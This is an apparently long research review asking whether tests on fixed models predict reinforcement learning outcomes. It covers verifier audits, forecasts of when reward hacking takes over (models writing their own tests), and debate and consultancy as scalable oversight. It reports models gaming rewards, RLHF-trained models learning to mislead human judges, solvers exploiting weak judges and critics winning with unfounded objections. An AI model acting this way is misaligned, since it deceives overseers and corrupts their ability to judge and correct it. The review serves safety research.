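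These are not forecasts. The team audited the verifiers on the training policies only after these runs had finished, and chose the constants to match the results. They also took u from the complete runs rather than from a pilot. A developer could do without u at some cost, since selection error alone still explains 77% of the variation in damage among optimistic verifiers, compared with 94% for the full relation. Among pessimistic ones the figures are 88% and 90%. (These percentages measure variation from zero, which makes them higher than the usual statistic.)

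Arunkumar and colleagues think optimistic verifiers do more harm because they reward something the model can easily do more of, such as citing every feature. Pessimistic verifiers mostly withhold reward from good answers, which wastes effort but doesn't teach the model a particular bad habit.

Whether a verifier's scores look too high or too low can depend on which answers a developer examines. On the untrained model's own explanations, the verifier with Claude Haiku gave an average of 0.884 when the true reward was 0.731, so the team expected hacking. On the template explanations, its scores were slightly too low and it ranked most pairs correctly, and training with it did no measurable harm. An audit also covers only the faults that its test answers contain. This one included padded explanations, but a verifier with an untested weakness could have passed with a low selection error.

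### What survived replication

The team then rewrote the training program for different software and hardware, and recorded predictions before the new runs. They varied the model, its preparation, the number of weights they trained and the numerical precision.

The same kinds of outcome recurred. Training with the sufficiency verifier again led to padding, and the damage was positive in all ten new comparisons, by more than two standard errors in seven. The recall-only verifier, which the team had predicted would also cause padding, did more damage, at 0.122. Optimistic verifiers were again worse for a given amount of selection error and learning signal. The constants were 0.565 and 0.175. Their ratio was 3.2, compared with 2.3 in the original runs, but the 95% interval for the new ratio runs from 1.0 to 10.5.

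The coefficients and the size of the damage did not replicate. In the first new set of runs, the original relation predicted damage of 0.311 for the sufficiency verifier, but the actual damage was 0.084. It predicted 0.389 for the decision-only verifier, the highest of the four faulty verifiers in that set, but the actual damage was 0.033, lower than for two of the others. The sufficiency verifier's damage was between 0.017 and 0.096 in all ten comparisons, while the average in the original runs was 0.218. Neither the number of trained weights nor numerical precision explained the difference.

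The model's starting ability may be part of the explanation. With a small Phi model, more fine-tuning before reinforcement learning raised the damage from 0.017 to 0.087, though that difference is only about 1.4 standard errors. Training settings matter too. In an early version of the experiment that didn't limit the size of each update, training with the verifier that misread 15% of features brought the true reward down to 0.083. With the limit and other changes, the true reward ended at 0.678. Auditing the verifier alone would give the same result for both runs, because they used the same verifier.

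The team also tried 14 real public policies. In the audit, the decision-only verifier was again close to chance and the sufficiency verifier was again optimistic. But the untrained model already explained these simpler policies well, and even the exact verifier gave no signal in 85 of 150 steps. The team could not distinguish any verifier's damage from zero. A developer can therefore use the audit to avoid optimistic verifiers with a high selection error, but not to calculate how much damage a given verifier will do.

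### Where the errors are and how fast they spread

An audit can also start from the original model's answers. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reports such an audit for the comparison of ordinary and stricter unit tests described earlier. The audit took 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the ordinary tests but failed the stricter ones. Training later rewarded more such programs on the tasks where the audit had found more, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The researchers had registered this prediction before training. The audit thus predicted which tasks would have more false rewards, although, as noted, these rewards did little harm in training.

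How common a bad behaviour is before training can indicate how soon it will spread. Researchers at the AI company Prime Intellect trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write stories about an ancient forest, with a hidden reward for using a particular word (*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints*, 2026). "Midnight" appeared in 1.56% of stories before training and in half of them after 18 steps. "Copper" began at 0.31% and took 45 steps to reach half. Even "Tuesday", which began at 0.16%, was just short of half after 100 steps.

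The hidden reward also took over sooner when the intended task was harder. In another experiment, the model wrote short texts under formatting rules, with a hidden reward for the word "silver". When the visible score was the average of seven checks, the model could improve it gradually, and "silver" took over at step 77. When the model had to pass every check to score at all, it almost always failed, and "silver" took over at step 38. If every answer in a group gets the same visible score, any difference in their total reward comes from the hidden reward. Telling the model not to write about metals or metallic colours made the takeover happen earlier, at step 41 instead of step 64. How common a trigger was didn't determine the outcome by itself in the arithmetic experiments either, because conditional advantage also mattered.

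### Simulating the run

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tested how well the starting rate predicts when hacking takes over, using 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems. The runs covered 33 recipes, each a combination of starting model, problem order and training settings. In most recipes, the model could cheat by writing its own test function. Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first step at which the model cheats in at least half of its sampled answers.

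How often a model cheated before training didn't determine how soon it reached the halfway point. One model started out cheating more often than another but took much longer to get there. The same starting model also reached it at very different times when the team changed the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of answers per problem. The timing varied considerably even between runs with the same settings.

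Chance has a large effect when cheating is rare. If a model cheats in 2% of its answers to a problem, a group of 16 answers has a 28% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁶) of containing at least one cheating answer, and a group of 64 has a 73% chance. A run that draws a few successful cheats early will reinforce them, while another run of the same recipe may not encounter any until later. The higher chance in larger groups may also explain why more answers per problem led to earlier hacking.

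SimHack imitates this process without training a language model. For each problem it stores the probabilities that the model will answer correctly, cheat or do something else, which it estimates from the original model's answers. At each simulated step, it draws a group of behaviours for every scheduled problem, computes their group-relative advantages and updates the probabilities for all problems. Apart from a term that smooths the updates, the rule is

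Δ(next) = Δ + η(A × Δ + b)

where Δ is how far training has moved the log-odds of cheating, or of a correct answer, relative to other behaviour. The learning rate sets η. A amplifies or dampens changes that have already happened, and b adds new ones. Both depend on the behaviours just drawn, so a successful cheat on one problem can make cheating more likely on others. The simulator learns the strength of these effects from real runs.

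Deng and colleagues fitted the simulation to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, then used it to predict the onset of hacking for eight recipes with a 4-billion-parameter version. They ran each recipe ten times to check. The median of 100 simulations was off by 11.3% on average, and the predicted and actual onsets had a rank correlation of 0.85. Using five real runs of each recipe to predict the other five gave an average error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67. The simulation can do better than real runs because the onset varies so much between runs that the median of five is a rough estimate. Both methods had an error of exactly zero for one recipe, probably because hacking never took over before the runs ended. Without that recipe, the average errors rise to about 13% for the simulation and 27% for the real runs.

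The team also used the simulator to help choose four orders for the training problems. In real training, hacking became dominant 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four standard ones. One of the standard orders put the problems where cheating was most likely first, so the improvement over a random order may be smaller.

SimHack needs reference training runs on the same set of problems, so it cannot forecast from fixed-model behaviour alone. Ten runs of the small model took about as much compute as three of the larger one, so the method is worthwhile when a developer wants to compare many recipes. SimHack also needs a reliable way to label cheating. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* requires even more, because it looks for signs of future hacking in checkpoints from the run itself. That 2026 paper reports that its warning score rises about 40 steps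 before the hacking rate does.

### Can training go beyond what sampling finds?

Good behaviour also has to appear before reinforcement learning can reward it. A common measure of what a model can already do is pass@k, the share of problems it solves in at least one of k attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the probability that it succeeds at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

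*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared pass@k before and after reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. With enough attempts per problem, the trained models fell behind the originals. On the Minerva benchmark, a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems before training than after, given 128 attempts per problem.

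A trained model can outperform the original on a single attempt but do worse when both get many attempts. Suppose the original model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the original model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only one.

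Yue and colleagues concluded that the original model sets an upper bound on what current reinforcement learning can reach. Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k in mathematics, so they read the original model's solutions to the hardest school-level problems it had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution was correctly reasoned. Even if the bound holds, it is a poor estimate of the result of training, because all six training algorithms they compared ended well below it.

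Later work disputes the bound. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted an answer as correct only if its reasoning was also correct, and found that training helped at every k. According to *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), a model learned during training to solve some problems it had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve others, so the total hid the gain. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) found that such gains can be temporary. On two benchmarks, coverage rose partway through training but ended below where it started.

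*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. It proves that the original model must overtake the trained model at large k if training does enough harm on hard problems that the original solves only occasionally, and that otherwise it need not. A developer can't predict the outcome from the original model's pass@k alone, because it also depends on how training changes performance on those problems.

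Coverage may still be useful for choosing a starting model. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints from one model's pretraining, and checkpoints with higher pass@k beforehand generally had higher pass@k afterwards. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports that when models have been fine-tuned in different ways, a high score after fine-tuning can be a misleading guide to which will do best after reinforcement learning. It recommends pass@k at large k and error on held-out fine-tuning examples as better guides.

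### Counting successful groups

If a behaviour doesn't appear in a thousand samples, a longer training run may still find it. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) studied how much training a rare behaviour needs, using small language models trained from scratch on nine million puzzle games. In the games, a key usually opens a chest. Sometimes the lock has changed, and a player whose key has failed twice should switch to a hammer. The team controlled how often the games showed this switch, then tested whether reinforcement learning would make the models adopt it.

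Most runs learned to switch either for all nine types of obstacle or for none. The best predictor was the number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win. The team calculated the expected number from the original model:

expected successful groups = Σ r × [1 − (1 − q)ᴺ]

The sum is over the training problems, where q is the probability that one attempt at a problem switches and wins, N is the number of attempts in a group, and r is the number of times training uses the problem. A run with about 35 successful groups had a 50% chance of learning the switch. The chance was about 10% with 10 successful groups and 90% with 80.

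Group size matters even if the total number of attempts stays the same, because it changes this count. Suppose a run makes 102,400 attempts, the switch can win on only one problem in 20, and an attempt at such a problem succeeds 5% of the time. In groups of four, the run has 25,600 groups, 1,280 of them on suitable problems. Each of those has a 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%, chance of containing a success, so about 237 are expected to contain one. In groups of 256, the run has only 400 groups, 20 of them on suitable problems. Nearly all 20 contain a success, but even 20 would be below the threshold. In the real experiment, with the same total number of attempts, nine of ten runs learned the switch with groups of four and only one of ten with groups of 256. Larger groups sped up hacking in Deng and colleagues' experiment, but the number of problems per step was fixed there, so the total number of attempts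 grew with group size.

The count also predicted when more training would help. When the switch made up at most one in 232 of the relevant decisions in the original games, none of 90 runs learned it. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues then gave 20 runs at the upper end of that range four or eight times as much training. They expected about 15 to learn the switch, and 15 did. Training may therefore still produce a behaviour, whether useful or harmful, that is missing from a modest sample. However, *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) shows that this can be impractical, because in the worst case, improving much on the original model with rewards for whole answers takes exponentially many reward checks.

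The threshold of 35 applies only to this game and training method. At lower learning rates, runs needed two to three times as many successful groups, and a formula fitted to some recipes failed to predict results for recipes outside their range. The models had at most 85 million parameters, and the one ordinary language model the team tried couldn't play whole games well enough to train. Developers could calculate the same count for a realistic task, but they would need some training runs to learn how many successful groups are enough.

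### Mistakes that never vary

More attempts don't help if the model makes the same mistake in all of them. Partial credit doesn't help either, because the model learns nothing from eight identical scores, whether they are all 0.75 or all 0.

*Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Sagtani and Garg, 2026) may describe a case of this. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model diagnosed faults in the set-up of AI training jobs, and a program scored each part of its answer. Fine-tuning on correct answers raised the average score on hard tasks from 0.309 to 0.828. Sixty further steps of reinforcement learning with GRPO raised it to 0.830. On the task types chosen in advance, the gain from GRPO was 0.22 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.51).

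After fine-tuning, 160 of the 200 hard tasks still had room for improvement. On 95 of them, the model earned the same score in all three test attempts. Sagtani and Garg hypothesize that this left reinforcement learning little to learn from. The training may also have been too short or too gentle. The same 60 training steps raised the original model's score by only 1.6 points, even though it had far more room to improve.

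A developer can check for repeated scores without any training by sampling several answers to each problem from the fixed model and counting the problems on which the scores differ. If the scores differ on only a few problems, reinforcement learning on those scores will probably start slowly, even if the model makes many mistakes.

### Which problems will improve?

A finer forecast would identify which individual problems training will help with. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) compared 18 trained versions, most of them published by other groups, of two small mathematics models. It covered problems that the original models solved in fewer than about one in ten attempts.

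Mostly the same problems improved across independent runs. Duan estimates that a perfect predictor would have a correlation with the average gain of 0.95 for one model and 0.91 for the other. The best signals available before training reached only 0.52 and 0.45. Dividing each by its estimated maximum and squaring gives 0.30 and 0.24, so these signals explained less than a third of the predictable variation. They included how often the original model solved a problem, the probability it assigned to a correct solution, and how often a larger model solved the problem. The larger model's solve rate was the strongest signal, and combining all the signals did not improve the prediction.

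Final accuracy was easier to predict. The same signals captured 54% and 58% of its predictable variation, because a model that starts better at a problem also tends to end up better at it. A measurement that predicts the final score well may therefore be a poor predictor of how much training improves it.

A checkpoint from someone else's training run predicted a new run's gains better than anything Duan measured before training. The checkpoint's gains correlated with the new run's at 0.52 for one model and 0.34 for the other, compared with 0.33 and 0.17 for all the earlier signals combined. Part of this advantage came from subtracting the same estimate of the original model's accuracy from both sets of results. With separate estimates, the checkpoint's correlations were 0.37 and 0.28, and the best single signal's were 0.28 and 0.21.

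The checkpoint must come from the same original model, because the two models' average gains had a correlation of only 0.25. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) also relies on earlier training. It combines models already trained on other rewards to approximate what reinforcement learning on a new reward would produce. A developer about to train a new model for the first time can't use either method.

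## Do tests of debate and assisted judging on fixed models carry over to training?

A weak judge may do better if it first reads arguments from the stronger models it oversees. In consultancy, one model argues for an answer and the judge accepts or rejects it. In debate, two models argue against each other and the judge decides which is right.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people answered hard questions while chatting with an error-prone language model. They did substantially better than the model alone and better than they did without it. But the model's weights stayed fixed, and training a model on people's verdicts rewards it for convincing them, which could make its help less useful.

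Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train models. Copies of a model would compete for a judge's verdict. They hoped honesty would be the best way to win, because an opponent can expose a lie. Kenton and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the theory guarantees accurate supervision only once training has converged. Most experiments have nevertheless used fixed models, which takes far less compute than training them.

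### When persuasion helps the judge

Experimenters usually have the consultant argue for the right answer half the time and for a wrong one the other half. If the judge accepts a share R of the right answers and a share W of the wrong ones, its accuracy is

accuracy = 1/2 + (R − W)/2

R − W is Youden's index again. Suppose the judge accepts 70% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, so its accuracy is 60%. A more persuasive consultant might raise these shares to 90% and 80%. The consultant then wins 85% of the time instead of 60%, but the judge's accuracy drops to 55%.

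In a debate between two copies of the same model, the judge's accuracy is the share of debates won by the copy with the right answer. Accuracy rises with the debaters' skill only if skill helps the copy with the right answer more than its opponent. Researchers can check this on a fixed model by making the debaters more persuasive without training them and measuring whether the judge's accuracy rises.

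### Persuasive debaters without training

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) ran this test on questions about science-fiction stories from the QuALITY dataset. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the question, two possible answers and the debaters' arguments, which could include verified quotations.

The team made debaters more persuasive with critique loops and with best-of-n, in which another model picked the argument most likely to convince the judge. Neither method used the correct answers, so both imitate training on the judge's approval. Best-of-n produced more persuasive debaters than critique loops did.

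The table gives the percentage of questions that judges answered correctly when debaters and consultants used best-of-16.

| Help for the judge | AI judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 60 |
| Consultancy | 54 | 78 |
| Debate | 76 | 88 |

The AI judge's accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive and fell as consultants became more persuasive. If training has the same effect as optimizing for persuasiveness, it should make the judge more accurate with debaters and less accurate with consultants. However, persuasiveness depended most on which language model played the debater, so much of the upward trend reflects differences between models, whereas training would change a single model.

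### A broader test with weaker results

Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated before judges ranging from the much weaker Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro. Debate beat consultancy on every task. But on text questions where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone, and it lowered accuracy when the judge and debaters were the same model.

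Best-of-4 made debaters more persuasive but did not make the judge significantly more accurate, and three rounds of argument were no better than one. The team called both results mildly negative signs for training, but added that trained debaters might learn to use extra rounds better.

They also let the consultant choose which answer to defend, which is closer to ordinary training on a judge's approval. The judges were about as likely to agree with a wrong choice as with a right one. In debate, the judges rejected many more of the wrong choices, but also more of the right ones. The team concluded that training on a weak judge's verdicts about a lone consultant could reinforce the consultant's mistakes.

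The team warned that prompting a model to debate gives little evidence of how it will behave after training rewards it for winning. These models had also already been trained to be honest, so they may have been poor at arguing for wrong answers.

### Debaters trained by self-play

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) tested the forecast on QuALITY in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on transcripts of debates. They then had the model debate copies of itself and used a version of DPO to train it to prefer speeches that made the judge more confident in its side. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which they had fine-tuned on human verdicts to make its confidence more reliable.

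Training raised the debater's win rate against other checkpoints from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, although training did not reward accuracy. Consultants also became more convincing, with their win rate rising from 36% to 50%, but the judge's accuracy with consultants showed no trend.

Khan and colleagues' results thus predicted the right direction for debate, but not for consultancy, where they had pointed to a decline. The judge may explain the difference. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael says the earlier AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. By the formula above, such a judge can't be more than 60% accurate, even if it accepts every right answer. A forecast from fixed models therefore depends on the judge as well as on the models that argue.

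The ranking also carried over, but debate's lead was smaller. Across checkpoints, the judge was right 77% of the time with debate and 68% with a single consultant, a gap of 9 points compared with Khan and colleagues' 22. The judge was right 75% of the time when it read speeches from two consultants who defended different answers without seeing each other's arguments, so most of debate's advantage came from reading both sides. One-round debates led to verdicts as accurate as those from two-round debates, as the fixed-model tests had suggested.

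This experiment used the kind of task on which fixed-model results had been most favourable. According to Arnesen and colleagues, an earlier attempt to train debaters on QuALITY did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. Neither experiment shows whether a model trained through debate gives better answers on its own, because the debaters did not choose their answers.

### Training on human approval

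Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured both the model's answers and people's ability to judge them. They used PPO to train one 7-billion-parameter model to answer QuALITY questions and defend its answers, and another to write programs. For the questions, they compared two reward models. One was trained to imitate human verdicts collected by Khan and colleagues, and the other to learn general preferences from Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest unit tests, which stood in for the simple tests that people tend to write.

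People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each question, with access to the story, and ten minutes for each program. Approval is the share of all answers they judged correct.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, points | Wrong verdicts, % | Wrong answers accepted, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on QuALITY | 6.0 | 42.9 to 58.5 | 41.0 to 65.1 |
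| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8 to 48.2 | 46.7 to 70.2 |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3 to 45.7 | 29.6 to 47.9 |

The models' true accuracy barely changed. People spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so less effort doesn't explain the decline in their judgement. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests the decline came from errors in the reward, not from reinforcement learning in general.

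The fixed-model tests of consultancy had predicted the direction of the change. Khan and colleagues had found that more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate, and Kenton and colleagues had warned about training on a weak judge's approval. But the error rate before training was a poor guide to the error rate after it. On questions with the QuALITY reward, people accepted 41% of wrong answers before training, and that rate rose by 24 percentage points after training.

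Close agreement with human judges can also give false reassurance about a reward. The programming reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the participants' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's. Training on it raised human approval, but its agreement with people could not show whether the programs would get better.

### Solutions that a smaller model can check

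Training can also make answers easier to judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family, the prover, to solve school mathematics problems so that a much smaller verifier could check its solutions. In each round, they first trained a fresh verifier to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones. They then trained the prover in two roles. In one, they rewarded it for correct and convincing solutions, and in the other for wrong but convincing ones, which gave the next verifier harder examples.

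A prover trained only to get the right answer became very accurate, but people with 45 seconds per solution got worse at telling whether its solutions were right. A prover trained with the game ended up with solutions that were as easy to judge as the original model's and considerably more accurate, though still less accurate than those of the prover trained only for correct answers.

Kirchner and colleagues measured the verifier's robustness by both best-of-n selection and training. For selection, they gave the verifier equal numbers of right and wrong solutions and checked whether the one it scored highest was right. For training, they counted how many reinforcement learning steps a new prover needed to reliably fool the verifier. Both measures improved over the rounds, so best-of-n correctly indicated the direction of the training result. However, the solutions used for selection came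 from a different prover each round, so part of the improvement in that measure may come from clearer solutions rather than a more robust verifier.

Verifier size makes the results of training harder to predict. Larger verifiers were harder to fool, but when the verifier was as large as the prover, further rounds didn't make it more robust. The prover's solutions were then accurate but hard for people to judge. The game worked best with verifiers that had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that other training settings would have helped the large verifier.

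The method also needs the right answers, so it shows that people's ability to check a model can survive training, but not that a weak judge can preserve that ability without them.

### Rehearsing debate training

Newer fixed-model experiments look more like the training they are meant to predict. A model proposes its own answer and a critic comments on it, so neither has to defend an assigned position. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this format on programs and visual logic puzzles, with five pairs of stronger debaters and weaker judges. It measured the judge's F1 score separately for right and wrong answers and averaged the two.

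Compared with consultancy, debate raised this average by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no significant difference in the other two. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. In those three pairs, the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often. That is encouraging for training, where accepting wrong answers tends to do more harm than rejecting right ones. Further rounds after the first critique added nothing, but Elasky and colleagues left open whether they would help in training.

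The research group Arcadia Alignment designed a best-of-n test to forecast debate training. For each question, a model writes 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and the judge scores each solution alongside each of its critiques. The test then simulates a proposer that favours high-scoring solutions and a critic that favours the most damaging critiques. It measures whether the selected solution is correct, which is closer to the aim of training than the judge's accuracy.

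Suppose the judge gives program A a score of 0.9 and program B a score of 0.7 before any criticism, so it picks A. An ordinary critique of each program lowers the scores to 0.5 and 0.65, so the judge picks B instead. The most damaging critiques lower the scores further, to 0.3 and 0.6, but the judge still picks B.

The actual results followed a similar pattern. On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic raised accuracy again, but optimizing the critic made almost no difference. Adding another round for the proposer to answer the critic helped with programs and visual puzzles but hurt with formal proofs.

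The main analysis covered only 28 questions, and the simulated debates cost about $500 per question. The group regards success in the test as necessary but not sufficient for success in reinforcement learning. One reason is that the test treats each question separately, whereas in training a model can learn a winning strategy on one question and use it on all the others.

### What happened in training

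Kenton and colleagues ran the corresponding training experiment in 2026. They trained a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition mathematics problems and to criticize solutions, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share r of votes that favoured the solution, and the critic's was 1 − r.

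On new problems, accuracy peaked at 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with rewards based on the true answers. Debate thus closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and true-answer rewards. The difference between debate and the judge alone was larger later in training, when the solver without a critic learned to exploit the judge and its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as closely related to the truth as before, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

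The best-of-n test correctly predicted that a critic would help and would reduce reward hacking, but it was less accurate about which reviewer is best to train on. In that test, a fixed critic did as well as an optimized one. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, however, training with a fixed critic gave results similar to or worse than training with the judge alone, so they consider it essential to train the critic along with the solver. The two experiments used different models and tasks, and the best-of-n test may have applied too little pressure for a better critic to matter, as Arcadia Alignment itself noted.

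Tests on fixed models correctly predicted the effect of extra rounds in training for one judge but not for another. With the ordinary judge, letting the solver reply to the critic brought no benefit, as Elasky and colleagues had found on fixed models. When the judge was not allowed to reason before its verdict, the reply made its verdicts more reliable and the solver more accurate. Training with this weaker judge and the reply almost matched the accuracy of training with the ordinary judge and a single critique.

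Elasky and colleagues' check might have ruled out this training run. Before training, the solver was slightly worse at the problems than the judge, which could solve about two-thirds of them. If the solver was no better at recognizing mistakes, the check would have predicted little benefit from using it as a critic. But the solver soon overtook the judge during training and became useful as a critic, which a test of the original model could have missed.

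The judge's accuracy could not have directly predicted the size of the gain from training. Even perfect rewards raised peak accuracy by only 4.7 points over the judge alone, so a 10-point improvement in the judge's verdicts could not have raised the peak by 10 points. The benefit also depends on when training stops. It is about 2 points if a developer stops each run at its best checkpoint, and more if both runs continue after the one without a critic starts to decline.

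Giving the judge more to compare didn't always help in training either. Arnesen and colleagues' judge was more accurate when it could read arguments for both answers together. But when Kenton and colleagues showed their judge two solutions side by side, without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw only one solution. The designs differ, because Kenton and colleagues' two solutions could give the same answer, but the result is a reason not to choose a training reward by how well it works on fixed arguments.

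### Instructions, judges and the kind of failure

Fixed-model tests often prompt a model to play a role, but training can override the prompt. Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers, which greatly lowered its initial accuracy. Since wrong answers earned less reward, the solver learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as a solver trained without it. A critic told to confirm correct solutions ended up behaving like one told to argue against every solution, because both earned rewards only when the judge rejected the solution. In both cases, the reward predicted the final behaviour better than the model's initial response to the prompt did.

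A concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) had a less favourable outcome. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, debate training on easier mathematics problems made the solver more accurate, but the critic increasingly won with unfounded objections. The original model was already close to the maximum at both solving these problems and judging solutions. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened it by limiting the length of its reasoning. Training helped the solver in both experiments, but the results differ on whether the judge remains reliable.

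Whether the judge is a human or an AI may also matter. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a difference in its title, and humans also outperformed AI judges in every comparison by Khan and colleagues. The debate training runs described here used AI judges, so their results may not carry over to human judges.

Tests on fixed models revealed a judge bias that later caused a failure in training, but not how large its effect would be. Khan and colleagues had noticed that AI judges favour longer arguments, and they limited each debater to 150 words per round. When Kenton and colleagues first trained a critic without a limit, its comments became much longer and it soon won almost every debate. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain subtle mistakes.
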